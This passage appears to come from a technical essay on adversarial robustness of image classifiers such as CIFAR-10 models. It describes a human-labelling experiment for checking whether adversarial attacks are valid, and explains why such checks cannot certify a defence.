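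Photographs are also a narrow substitute for the full range of images people can recognise. People recognise drawings of cats, and they recognise a photograph of a cat after a faint change in any of the 3,072 directions. Such faint changes barely affect the participation ratio. The comparison with people is therefore weaker than the comparison between networks, although ordinary networks almost certainly give confident labels to a vast number of images in which people would see nothing.

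### What human judgement can certify

People can certify an individual attack. If an image is within the budget and viewers still call it a house, a model that answers "road" has made a genuine mistake. Finding out how many of an attack's successes are valid takes a small experiment:

1. Draw the attacked images at random. If about 28% are invalid, as on CIFAR-10, roughly 310 images give that share to within five points.
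2. Show each image to several people who have not seen the original, with no time limit. Offer every label in the dataset, as well as "no clear object". With a thousand classes, broader categories are more practical.
3. Show the clean originals to a different group, to find the images that were unclear before the attack.
4. Treat an attack as invalid if most people name the original correctly but not the attacked version. Record separately how often they choose the model's wrong label.
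5. Include images on which the attack failed to change the model's answer, in case it changed the true class instead.

Such an experiment can correct a robustness score in either direction, but it can't certify a defence, because viewers judge only the images that an attack produces. Suppose that AutoAttack fools a model on 30 of 100 images and viewers decide that all 30 attacks are invalid. The model would then have no known mistakes among the valid images. But masked gradients could have kept AutoAttack from finding a valid adversarial example for each of the other 70, and viewers would never have seen those examples.
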